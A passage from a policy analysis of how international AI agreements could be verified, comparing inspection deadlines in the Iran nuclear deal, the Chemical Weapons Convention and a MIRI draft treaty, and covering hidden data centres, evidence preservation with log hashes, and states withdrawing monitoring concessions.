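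Electricity records could bring that ceiling closer to the real figure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Over 24 days they would use about 75 gigawatt-hours, which a supplier's meters should have recorded. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think that inspectors could convert a reasonably accurate energy figure into an approximate number of FLOP, but warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. If a site also serves customers, its electricity bill does not show whether the chips were training a new model or answering questions with an old one.

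Chips can be installed faster than a data centre can be built. Nvidia announced in October 2024 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had begun training at its 100,000-chip Colossus site in Memphis 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. The whole project, including the building work, took 122 days. An operator with an empty but fully equipped hall might therefore be able to fill it within the 24 days. Even if inspectors found the hall empty, they could not be sure it would still be empty a month later.

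Operators can also take equipment out quickly. In December 2022 Twitter removed more than 700 server racks from a data centre in Sacramento in three days, as Walter Isaacson recounts in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023), though the hurried move later caused outages. Racks of AI chips are heavier than those ordinary server racks, many have liquid cooling, and the operator would need another site with enough power to run them. Moving a few thousand chips in 24 days seems feasible, but moving 100,000 would be a major operation that other governments might well notice.

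If the chips were gone, inspectors would be in much the same position as at Turquzabad, the Tehran warehouse where they found traces of uranium but not the containers. They could show that the hall had power and cooling for 10,000 chips, and perhaps that someone had recently used it, but they would not know where the chips were.

Purchase records help here because the sellers and other governments have copies. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. The records are weakest where export controls have led to smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world's stock. Its 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

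The Chinese government may know about smuggled chips and could declare them under an agreement. But inspectors who compared its declaration with sales records would not know what total to expect. The IAEA had the same problem with Iran's centrifuges after it could no longer monitor the workshops that made them.

Logs and code would be the most informative evidence of what the site had computed, and the easiest to destroy. By day 24, an inspector would see only what the operator had chosen to keep, unless the agreement had required tamper-evident logs from the start. The operator could try to explain a gap in the logs as routine deletion or a fault, and inspectors might be unable to disprove it.

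IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* puts the weights of leading AI models at around a terabyte or more and argues that their size makes them easier to protect against thieves. Size gives much less protection against the owner, who could copy a terabyte in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second. Inspectors who found the weights could test the model and estimate from its size how much computing it had needed, but they could conclude very little if they found none. Enriched uranium that leaves one building has to be in another, and inspectors can ask to see it, whereas a government can keep a copy of a model that it hands over for inspectors to delete.

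People remember their work for much longer than 24 days, so a delay damages testimony less than it damages files. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat staff interviews and whistleblower programmes as two of six independent ways to check compliance, and consider them among the few that are nearly ready to use. They are unsure how well these two would work, because that depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

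Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent for whistleblowing from finance. Three whistleblowers exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch, which agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016, and US regulators awarded them a combined $83 million. They had legal protection and could expect a reward, whereas an engineer on a secret government project would risk prison and might be told what to say during the 24 days.

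### How likely are inspectors to find a hidden site?

Inspectors can use this evidence only if they know where to go. Published estimates mostly cover the share of chips that inspectors could locate or the size of site that satellites could detect, rather than the probability of finding a particular hidden data centre.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to verified limits on AI, has the most optimistic figures. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the plan. Most chips are in enormous data centres, and sales records would lead to most of the others. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, similarly say that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments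 could declare.

The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. Together they could match GPT-4's training in two days if they were all in one place, but no single country would have all of them. The AI Futures Project also calculates that a country using its hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which would make a 24-day delay trivial. But in *Additional research for Plan A*, its list of open questions, the group says that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

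Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic, especially about smaller sites. They rely partly on a test in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every one in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less. They caution that this is a single analysis based on public information and that intelligence agencies may do better. The table combines their judgements with the computing that each size of site could do in 24 days.

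| H100s | Power | Chance of finding the site | FLOP in 24 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Good; a state would find it difficult to hide | 8.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Good if nobody is hiding it, uncertain otherwise | 8.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Much lower | 8.3 × 10²³ |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Very low from outside | 8.3 × 10²² |

The number of data centres is part of the difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A government could investigate all the large ones in a rival's territory, but it could not request inspections of thousands of small ones, however short the access deadline was.

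A state might also spread a training run across many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. MIRI has an interest in that conclusion because its draft treaty depends on it. Still, the conclusion is plausible for a large operation, because every extra site needs staff, equipment and power, and any one site could expose the rest. The paper assumes that inspectors would combine several methods, so it doesn't really conflict with the finding that satellites alone miss small sites.

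*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure by the strongest widely used system of nuclear inspections, which includes the Additional Protocol and depends on tips from intelligence agencies. This is somewhat encouraging, but a programme that a state successfully hid would not appear in the record. Intelligence agencies have also been looking for enrichment plants for decades, and for secret data centres only recently, if at all.

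### Is a long deadline good enough for limits on hardware?

An agreement could limit hardware, for example by banning undeclared clusters above a certain size, instead of relying on inspectors to catch a training run in progress. A data centre with 100,000 chips can't vanish in 24 days, so inspectors could arrive late and still prove a violation.

This is largely right for the biggest sites. Construction takes months and is visible from above, so other governments should have time to request an inspection before the chips are running. Hardware limits can also slow down a violation. *A Narrow Path* would cap the speed of any one cluster at 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, and *Keep the Future Human* would cap it at 10²⁰. If the caps refer to peak speed, they correspond to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A site that respected the *Keep the Future Human* cap would need 289 days to reach that proposal's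 limit on training, so a 24-day delay would still leave inspectors 265 days.

The reply is weaker for an agreement with strict limits. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s. Sixteen chips fit in a corner of a server room, and someone could remove them in an hour. At a site with 10,000 chips, the operator might remove the chips and leave only the building, and that many chips could break the draft's training limit in three days. A strict agreement therefore needs faster access than a loose one, and to sites that are harder to find.

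The MIRI draft also restricts research, and hardware limits do little to enforce those restrictions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking such restrictions and treats the detection of covert projects as a separate category. A small team testing new training methods may need few chips, and most of what it learns is in its files and its members' heads. Inspectors who arrived on day 24 would depend heavily on what the team was willing to tell them.

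Even at a large site, inspectors might prove the violation too late to undo it. If they find 100,000 undeclared chips on day 24, they can demand that the state shut them down, which would prevent the next training run. But the site could have finished training a model of GPT-4's scale by day 6, and the state could keep running a copy on far fewer chips than it took to train.

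## What would a workable access deadline for AI facilities look like?

A workable system would probably set several deadlines instead of one. Within hours of a request, the host state would have to stop anyone from deleting files or removing chips, and inspectors would enter within about a day. The inspection would go ahead unless a large majority of governments voted to stop it. Under the Iran deal, Iran did not have to keep anything at the site in place during the 24 days, and it took five votes to press Iran for access.

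Nobody seems to have published an analysis of what the 24-day procedure would mean for AI facilities. The closest work is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), which takes the IAEA as a model for monitoring computing and credits it with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment in the early 2000s. That credit is generous, since the IAEA learned of Natanz from others, and the episode predates the deal. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has an inspection clause with deadlines, but they modelled the clause on the chemical weapons ban. Any lesson for data centres from the 24-day procedure is therefore an inference from the treaty texts and Iran's record.

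### Faster rules in other treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a ban in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, contains the main rules, and an annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable.

The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. It must do so within 12 hours of receiving the request, by a vote of three quarters of its members (31 of 41). Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part, and the Council's deliberations may not delay the team.

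After the team arrives, the host has up to 36 hours to bring it to the site. The two sides can then argue for up to 72 hours about the site's boundary, but the host must let inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival. A host that received the minimum notice therefore has at most 120 hours, or five days, from notice to access. At some declared plants, inspections can begin only 27 hours after the team arrives, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), a US government guide for companies.

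The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty also requires its members to allow on-site inspections, but it has never entered into force. Its Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide on an inspection request, and at least 30 of the council's 51 members would have to approve it.

| | Iran deal | Chemical weapons ban | Test ban treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | The IAEA | Any member | Any member | Any member, or the council itself |
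| Explanation first | Required, no deadline | Optional, up to 10 days | Optional | Optional, up to 5 days |
| Votes | 5 of 8 to press for access | Three quarters of the council to stop it | 30 of 51 to approve it | Consensus to approve it |
| Time to decide | 7 days, after 14 days of talks | 12 hours | 96 hours | No limit in the inspection clause |
| Access | 24 days after the request | 108 hours after the team reaches the country | Team reaches the country within 6 days of the request | 24 hours after the council calls for it |

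### Who may ask, and with what evidence?

Under the Iran deal, a government that suspected a violation had to persuade the IAEA to act, whereas a member of the chemical weapons ban can request an inspection itself. It can first ask the organisation's head in confidence whether a team is ready, then file the request and withhold the exact location until the 12 hours' notice is due. This secrecy would be useful against a state like Iran, which obtained confidential IAEA documents.

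An AI agreement would need something similar, because intelligence agencies are the most likely to notice an undeclared data centre. But rival governments might use requests to see each other's best facilities. The chemical weapons ban discourages this by letting its Council consider making a government pay for an inspection if its request was abusive. Scher and colleagues add a cap of 20 challenge inspections a year in each member's territory. Wasil and colleagues note that New START, a US-Russian nuclear weapons treaty, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. Twenty would be plenty for large data centres but few for the thousands of small ones.

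The evidence a request needs depends on who judges it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the accuser to include "all appropriate information", but no one has to find it convincing, and even a weak request goes ahead unless 31 members vote it down. The MIRI draft requires "credible information", which its council weighs. The convention's lower standard suits AI facilities better, because a government may know only that a building has ten megawatts of unexplained power and cooling. That is a good reason to look inside, even though it is weak evidence of a violation.

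The host also learns something from any evidence in the request. An accuser could limit this by telling the host only the site and the rule it suspects the operator of breaking, with a short summary of the evidence, and showing the rest to the inspectors.

### When does the clock start, and how long should it run?

A short deadline does little good if it starts only after a stage with no time limit. In the Iran deal, the 24 days began only after inspectors had asked Iran for an explanation, and that stage had no deadline. The chemical weapons ban encourages members to seek an explanation first but lets them request an inspection without one.

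Scher and colleagues also let a member skip the step of asking for an explanation. If one member does raise a concern, the other must acknowledge it within 36 hours and answer it within five days. They halved the ten days allowed in the chemical weapons ban because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five may be too long. But their 24-hour deadline for access starts only when the council calls for an inspection. The inspection clause sets no deadline for that decision, so the council, rather than the accused state, now controls the stage with no time limit.

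Shortening the access deadline from 24 days to one would make a large difference for medium-sized sites, but no realistic notice period is short enough for the largest sites under a strict compute limit. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the MIRI draft's limit on total compute for a training run within the five days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but would get only about a third of the way there in 24 hours. A cluster of 100,000 would pass it in about seven hours, before most inspectors could arrive.

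Inspectors already stationed at declared data centres could avoid the wait for access. The MIRI draft provides for continuous on-site verification, so a challenge inspection would matter mainly for undeclared buildings. The draft gives another reason for setting deadlines in hours, which is the hope that members will wait for a ruling before acting on their own. Under the draft, such action can include military strikes.

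Getting inspectors into an AI facility quickly is easier than checking what its chips have been doing, which may not be possible even with access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive. The paper also cites a four-level scale for AI audits, whose top level combines short-notice visits with hardware tests and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. The scale's creators consider its highest assurance levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

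### Who decides, and what if nobody does?

An AI agreement should probably use the chemical weapons rule, because many governments would have a reason to keep quiet in a dispute between the United States and China. Under that rule, a government that is undecided, absent or afraid of offending the accused helps the inspection go ahead, whereas it would help to block an inspection that required votes in favour.

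In Iran's case, the US withdrawal left the Western participants short of five votes. Under the chemical weapons rule, by contrast, stopping an inspection would have taken six of the seven remaining members. Iran could not have voted, so Russia and China would have needed France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the EU to vote with them. A rule that requires a fraction of the current members, rather than a fixed number of votes, also keeps working when a member leaves.

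The MIRI draft requires its Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, to approve each inspection by consensus. The inspection clause does not exclude the accused state from the decision. If the accused state can take part, either country could veto inspections on its own territory, a power Iran never had.

Scher and colleagues chose this rule because they think an agreement will survive only if both powers control it, and they expect each power to rely heavily on its own intelligence agencies. The rule would also work well when both powers wanted to inspect a third country. But if one power blocked the other's inspection, the accuser would have to choose, without having seen the site, between doing nothing, imposing sanctions and using force.

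Even a strong default rule may go unused. No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the chemical weapons ban took effect. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma, a coalition led by the United States bombed Syrian sites it linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) questions the choice of one of those sites and argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

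Governments may avoid requesting inspections because a request is a public accusation, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. The threat of inspection may also have deterred some cheating, but there is no good way to measure that. An AI agreement could make requests less confrontational by giving each member, as New START did, a yearly quota of visits that it can use without alleging anything. Members would then be more likely to have practised the procedure before a crisis.

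### What must stay in place meanwhile?

A training run can end and its files can disappear within hours, so what happens between the notice and the inspectors' arrival matters more than the exact length of the wait. The Iran deal had no rule for this period. The chemical weapons ban does, though its rule suits chemicals better than data. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Once inspectors reach the site, they watch the exits themselves and can search departing vehicles, within limits.

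The annex exempts people and their private cars from these searches. The exemption makes sense for a plant suspected of making nerve gas by the tonne. But someone could walk out of a data centre with an AI model on a few drives, and would more likely send it over the network. Scher and colleagues partly deal with this by letting officials from another member search people as well as vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours, but their inspection clause does not mention the site's network connection.

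*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and estimates that this could be ready in less than two years. Inspectors would also install cameras, pointed mainly at the chips, to show whether anyone removes or alters them. The paper notes that joint monitoring of network traffic could make it harder to move model weights improperly. All of this has to be installed in advance, so it can protect evidence at declared sites but not at secret ones.

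At a secret site, inspectors would depend on the host to preserve records. They could make the records harder to fake by demanding a digital fingerprint of each log and model file within hours. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, which changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal its contents. Inspectors who later read the originals could check that they match their fingerprints. This would stop an operator from rewriting its logs over the next three days, but not from handing over the fingerprint of a log it had forged months earlier.

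Hardware can be faked too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends checking the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against records, possibly during unannounced visits. It also warns that companies can stage such inspections, citing the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Inspectors should therefore choose the racks themselves after they arrive.

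Freezing a site would cost an innocent operator a modest amount of money. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, pausing 10,000 of them for a day costs $480,000, which an accuser who abused the procedure could be made to repay.

### Trade secrets and espionage

Companies and armies have good reasons to fear inspectors. An AI developer's most valuable secrets are its model weights and training methods, and both are in the building inspectors want to enter. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. In the same decade, American intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Scher and colleagues concede that verification under their draft could leak sensitive information.

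The usual answer is managed access, which lets the host hide what is irrelevant to the inspection. Under Chemical Weapons Convention rules, a host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and admit only one inspector to certain rooms. It can limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. It can also have inspectors pick a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides isn't part of a violation.

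These rules would need changing for AI. Logging off the computers at a chemical plant hardly hinders inspectors, who are not there to check them, but a host that covered the racks and logged off the machines at a data centre would be hiding what inspectors had come to check.

Proposals for inspecting AI facilities therefore try to limit what inspectors learn from the machines. Wasil and colleagues would give inspectors enough access to confirm that no unauthorised training run is under way, but not enough to see what tasks the chips are performing. The paper on an "IAEA for AI" suggests inspecting only the largest clusters, and perhaps only checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. Baker and colleagues describe a more thorough option in which a small computer cluster, secured by both sides, reruns part of the declared work and compares the results,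 so that the secrets stay on that cluster. They say much of the technology still has to be built or tested against people trying to cheat it.

Faster access makes espionage slightly easier, because the host has less time to put secrets away. But what inspectors can see and take with them matters much more than when they arrive, and 24 hours is long enough to clear desks and cover screens. The host can also agree on the details of access to each declared site years in advance. The risk is greatest at an undeclared military site, where there is no such agreement and the host may fear, as Iran has said it does, that an attack will follow.

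The choice of inspectors is another safeguard. The chemical weapons ban bars nationals of both the accuser and the accused from the inspection team. In a dispute between the United States and China, that would exclude most of the people who know how the largest AI clusters work. The MIRI draft instead has both sides approve each inspector from lists drawn up in advance. This is more practical, as long as a state cannot delay a visit by rejecting everyone on the list.

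### What regulators can already demand

The EU's AI Act already sets out deadlines and penalties for access to AI models. The European Commission can ask a company for documents about a general-purpose model. If the documents aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself and demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. Each demand must give reasons and set a deadline.

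A company that fails to provide access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The European Commission can impose the fine without a vote by the member states, and the company can challenge it in court afterwards. These powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, so there is little experience of how they work under pressure.

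The AI Act's evaluation power covers testing a model, not entering a data centre. EU competition law offers a better parallel for surprise visits. The Commission's inspectors can arrive unannounced at a company's offices, copy files and seal rooms overnight. In 2008 the Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal. It did not have to prove that anyone had taken documents from the room, because breaking the seal was an offence in itself. An AI agreement could likewise make deleting a log an offence in itself.

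Both examples depend on a regulator with legal authority over a company that wants to keep doing business. No one has such authority over the United States or China. Domestic law still matters to a treaty because private companies own most large data centres and might refuse to open them even when their government has agreed. In the United States, if a company does not consent to a chemical inspection, the inspection goes ahead under a criminal warrant, according to the Department of Commerce's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* (2023). A country that accepted a 24-hour deadline for data centres would need a similar law, and judges ready to act within the day.

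### A sample clause

The following clause illustrates how these choices might fit together. It does not come from any draft treaty, and the numbers are rough judgements.

1. Any member, or the agreement's technical body, may request an inspection. The request names the site and the rule that the requester suspects the operator of breaking, and summarises the evidence.
2. The technical body notifies the host state immediately. All deadlines run from that notice, and a request for explanations does not delay them.
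3. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of the members entitled to vote reject it as abusive or irrelevant. The requester and the host may not vote.
4. The host meets the deadlines in the table below. It may protect secrets, but must then satisfy the inspectors in another way by the same deadline. A missing record counts as a missed deadline.
5. If the host misses a deadline, it switches off declared chips equal in computing power to those suspected at the site, and other members stop supplying it with AI chips. The amount it must switch off doubles every week until inspectors get access. Three quarters of the members entitled to vote may suspend these measures.

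| | What the host must do | What inspectors must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Running workloads | Pause all training and save its current state within 2 hours | Examine the saved work within 24 hours |
| Records | Stop all deletion within 2 hours; send fingerprints of logs and model files within 6 | Read the originals on site within 72 hours |
| Hardware | Stop chips from leaving and record all traffic out within 2 hours | Enter within 24 hours and finish counting within 120 |

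Workloads change by the minute, so they have the shortest deadlines. Records get more time because reading them exposes the most secrets, and the fingerprints protect them in the meantime. Counting thousands of chips takes days, but nobody can remove them unnoticed if someone is watching the gate.

If the council had only two members, the United States and China, nobody would be left to vote when one accused the other, so every inspection would go ahead. Both governments might find that hard to accept. A yearly cap like the one in the MIRI draft would limit the number of these inspections.

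### What would happen after a refusal?

Suppose that at 09:00 on 1 March the technical body notifies a state about a building suspected of holding 10,000 undeclared H100s. The state replies that the building is a military site and refuses to cooperate. It misses the first deadline at 11:00. The voting period ends at 21:00 without a large majority against the inspection. At 09:00 on 2 March the inspectors are at the gate, and nobody lets them in.

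By then every member knows that the state has refused. Under the Iran deal, the penalty could have taken until day 89. Like snapback, the sample clause's penalty applies unless members vote to stop it, but it starts small and members can use it more than once. The state would have to switch off the equivalent of 10,000 declared H100s in the first week and 160,000 after four weeks. If it has nothing to hide, it would lose much less by opening the building.

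After a refusal, members would still not know what was inside the facility. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation, and that governments can presume a refusal conceals a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption would sometimes be wrong, since a state might be protecting an unrelated military secret. Managed access gives an innocent state a way to prove it is complying, so refusing to offer any alternative would be more incriminating than refusing full access.

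A determined state could also ignore the penalty by refusing to switch anything off and expelling the inspectors from its declared sites. Losing chip deliveries would hurt a country that imports its chips, but it would hurt China much less because China is building its own supply chain. Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation among the possible ways to control declared chips, and this would not need the host's cooperation at the time. However, few governments would want a rival to be able to shut down their chips, and remote deactivation would not work on undeclared chips that lacked the mechanism.

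The clause works better against a hesitating state, or one that wants to stay in the agreement while hiding a single project. Such a state might admit the inspectors on time but tell them a storage failure had wiped the logs. Under the fourth rule, the missing logs would trigger the penalty without anyone having to prove the failure was deliberate. But if a prohibited training run had just finished in the building, the operator could have sent the model elsewhere before the first deadline at 11:00.

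## Which monitoring concessions at AI facilities could be taken back?

A host state could take back almost all of its monitoring concessions. It could stop reporting its workloads within minutes, disconnect cameras within hours and send resident inspectors home within a day. Destroying chips is much harder to reverse, because the owner has to buy or build new ones, and publishing a model's weights is permanent. Inspectors who return after a withdrawal can usually count the chips again, but they can't find out what the chips computed in the meantime unless someone kept records that the inspectors have reason to trust.

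### How fast each concession can end

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap training runs and accept the same monitoring measures at their declared data centres. The table lists the measures roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse. The times are rough estimates.

| Concession | Time to reverse it | What the other side loses | Can inspectors rebuild a baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload reporting | Minutes | Knowledge of what the chips are computing | Not for the unreported period |
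| Cameras | Minutes to hours | Assurance that nobody has moved or altered chips | Yes for the number of chips, by recounting |
| On-chip monitoring | Minutes to block reports, longer to defeat the logging | The most detailed view of each chip's work | Yes, if the chips kept logging and the logs are genuine |
| Resident evaluators | A day | People who can ask questions and notice what reports leave out | Partly, from interviews and surviving records |
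| Chips stored under seal | Hours to break the seals, days or weeks to install the chips | Assurance that the chips are idle | Yes for the number, no for any work they did |
| Model weights deleted | Minutes from a hidden copy, otherwise days to months of retraining | Assurance that nobody is using the model | No, because nobody can prove that no copy exists |
| Chips destroyed | Months or years | The reduction in computing power, as new chips arrive | Yes, from sales records and a new count |
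| Model weights published | Never | Nothing, since others keep their copies | Inspectors don't need one for that model |

After a year away, inspectors could recount the chips and check the total against sales records, which they could not do for Iran's home-made centrifuges. Smuggled or domestically made chips would still leave some doubt about the total.

But a complete count doesn't reveal how the owner used the chips, which would look exactly the same after a month of prohibited training.

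On-chip monitoring could leave a better record. Baker and colleagues describe chips with security features that log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. A host could block the reports at once, but if it couldn't switch off the logging, returning inspectors could read what the chips had stored. On-chip monitoring still has unsolved technical problems, and one side may not trust the other's chip suppliers. A designer could also make chips stop working when their reports stop, so a host that withdrew would lose the use of them. But Baker and colleagues urge caution with monitoring that also serves as enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

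One country could reverse some steps faster than the other. A country whose companies get new chips first could replace destroyed ones sooner than a country under export controls, so destroying the same number would be a smaller sacrifice for it. The side that sends inspectors can also end an arrangement, as the IAEA did when it pulled its staff out of Iran in June 2025 for safety reasons.

Publishing a model's weights gives a rival a permanent way to test that model. It also gives the model to everyone else, possibly including the people an agreement was meant to keep it from, and it doesn't show whether the developer has a stronger, unpublished model.

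If a host withdrew every monitoring concession, other governments would still have some information. Wasil and colleagues classify five of ten verification methods as needing little or no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite imagery, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The host can still interfere with these, for example by putting a data centre underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water or buying equipment through shell companies. An agreement could forbid such interference, as the START nuclear treaties did for satellites. However, these methods mostly help find sites and reveal little about what a known site is computing.

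### Why negotiators accept concessions that can be revoked

A government risks little by accepting cameras that it can later disconnect. It can find out whether inspectors leak secrets, and whether the other side delivers what it promised, before agreeing to anything more intrusive. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems had replaced weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can expand quickly if they later want to.

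A revocable concession also gives a government something to withdraw if the other side cheats. After the United States left the nuclear deal, no court could restore Iran's sanctions relief, and Iran's own commitments were most of what it had to bargain with. If Iran had been unable to withdraw any of them, the United States would have faced fewer consequences for leaving, and Iran would have had more reason to refuse the deal in the first place.

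Withdrawing monitoring does damage that remains after the dispute is settled. When restored sanctions are lifted again, the target has lost income but can resume trading, whereas inspectors who are shut out for six months permanently lose continuity of knowledge, their unbroken record of what happened. Such a gap is worse for AI than for enrichment, because a government that used those months to train a prohibited model can keep the model after monitoring resumes. An injured party that retaliates by withdrawing monitoring can therefore make the agreement harder to repair, even if both sides want to repair it.

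Iran's conduct suggests a less harmful way to retaliate. From 2019 to early 2021 it exceeded the deal's nuclear limits but left the extra monitoring in place, so everyone could see how far it had gone. An AI agreement could similarly let a country that believed it had been cheated suspend the limit on its training runs immediately, but require it to keep reporting those runs for some months. The other side would lose the protection of the limit but could still see how far it was being exceeded. Exceeding a training limit can be irreversible, however, so this works better for modest breaches than for models that either side considers dangerous.

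### An AI version of Iran's 2021 stopgap

Under the technical understanding of February 2021, monitoring equipment kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and threatened to delete them. A state hosting AI facilities might do something similar in a dispute over chip exports. It could stop sharing the logs of a data centre with 10,000 chips but have the developer keep recording for 90 days. It would offer to release the logs if chip deliveries resumed within that time and threaten to delete them otherwise.

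Inspectors in Iran had seals to protect the recordings. For digital logs, inspectors could also use a cryptographic hash, which the sample clause calls a digital fingerprint. A common method, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, however large the file is. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3.

The arrangement would work as follows:

1. Every hour, the developer's system writes a log of which chips ran, what job they were doing and how many operations they performed.
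2. The system adds a long random number to the log. Without it, an inspector could write out likely versions of a simple log, hash each one and see which matched.
3. It also adds the previous hour's hash. This links the logs in a chain, so nobody can later remove an hour or change the order without breaking the links.
4. It calculates the new log's hash and sends it to the inspectors within minutes. The log itself stays with the developer.
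5. The inspectors record the time of arrival and send copies of the hash to several governments, so that they can't be accused of changing it.
6. If the dispute ends, the developer hands over the logs and random numbers. The inspectors recalculate each hash and compare it with the one they received at the time.

Ninety days would produce 2,160 hashes. Together they take up less than 70 kilobytes, so the host would give away almost nothing by sending them. Each hour would then have one of four outcomes.

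| What inspectors have | What they can conclude |
|---|---|
| A hash and a matching log | Nobody has changed the log since the hash was sent |
| A hash and a log that doesn't match | Someone has altered or replaced the log, or a file is damaged |
| A hash but no log | The developer had committed to a file and has lost, deleted or withheld it |
| No hash | The developer recorded nothing or failed to report, and inspectors knew within the hour |

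The developer could replace a log undetected only with a second file that has the same hash. Preparing two files with the same hash in advance would take roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts with the best known general method. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need around ten trillion years.

Hashes would have improved on what the IAEA had at Karaj, the centrifuge workshop where a camera's storage unit disappeared after an explosion. If that camera had sent a hash every hour, inspectors would have known whether it kept reporting until the explosion, though they still would not have had the video.

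### What the hash leaves unsolved

A hash can't force the host to disclose the logs or prevent the host from deleting them. If chip deliveries don't resume, the host can keep the logs, and the inspectors are left with 2,160 codes that they can't turn back into data. If the host deletes a log, the hash shows only that the file once existed, and Iran's tactic of announcing a deletion in advance would work just as well here.

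The hardest problem is ensuring that the log is complete. A developer could leave 1,000 chips out of it, or record a prohibited training run as ordinary customer traffic, and then hash the false log on time. Every hash would match, but inspectors could conclude only that the developer had not changed the log since hashing it.

Researchers working on verified training records try to close this gap by checking logs against something the developer doesn't fully control. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they hold in memory, for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of training and see whether they got the same result.

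The partial rerun on a secure cluster that Baker and colleagues describe could use a related technique called proof-of-learning. They would pair the rerun with power meters or other sensors that independently estimate how much computing the site did. If the declared jobs add up to less than that estimate, something is missing from the logs.

The total has to be quite accurate for this to work. Suppose the meters suggest that the 10,000 chips did 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. With a 10% margin of error, 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's entire limit for a training run, could go unnoticed. A developer could also understate its chips' efficiency. If they ran at 40% of peak speed and it claimed 30%, it could hide about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Baker and colleagues list both problems as open research questions: how to estimate the computing a site should have achieved, and how to spot code and data designed to fool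 a partial rerun.

The sensors also have to keep running during the dispute. If a host stopped sharing logs, leaving the power meters connected would be much more useful than providing only hashes.

### Making withdrawal slower or more costly

The simplest remedy is a long notice period. Iran gave eight days' notice in 2021. With 90 days, inspectors could count every chip again, collect a last set of hashes and copy whatever records the agreement allowed, which would at least give them a recent baseline. The drawback is that a government with a genuine grievance would have to admit its rival's inspectors for three more months. A government could also ignore the notice period and shut inspectors out immediately. Doing so would be a clear violation, which may help other governments agree on a response, but inspectors would still have no access.

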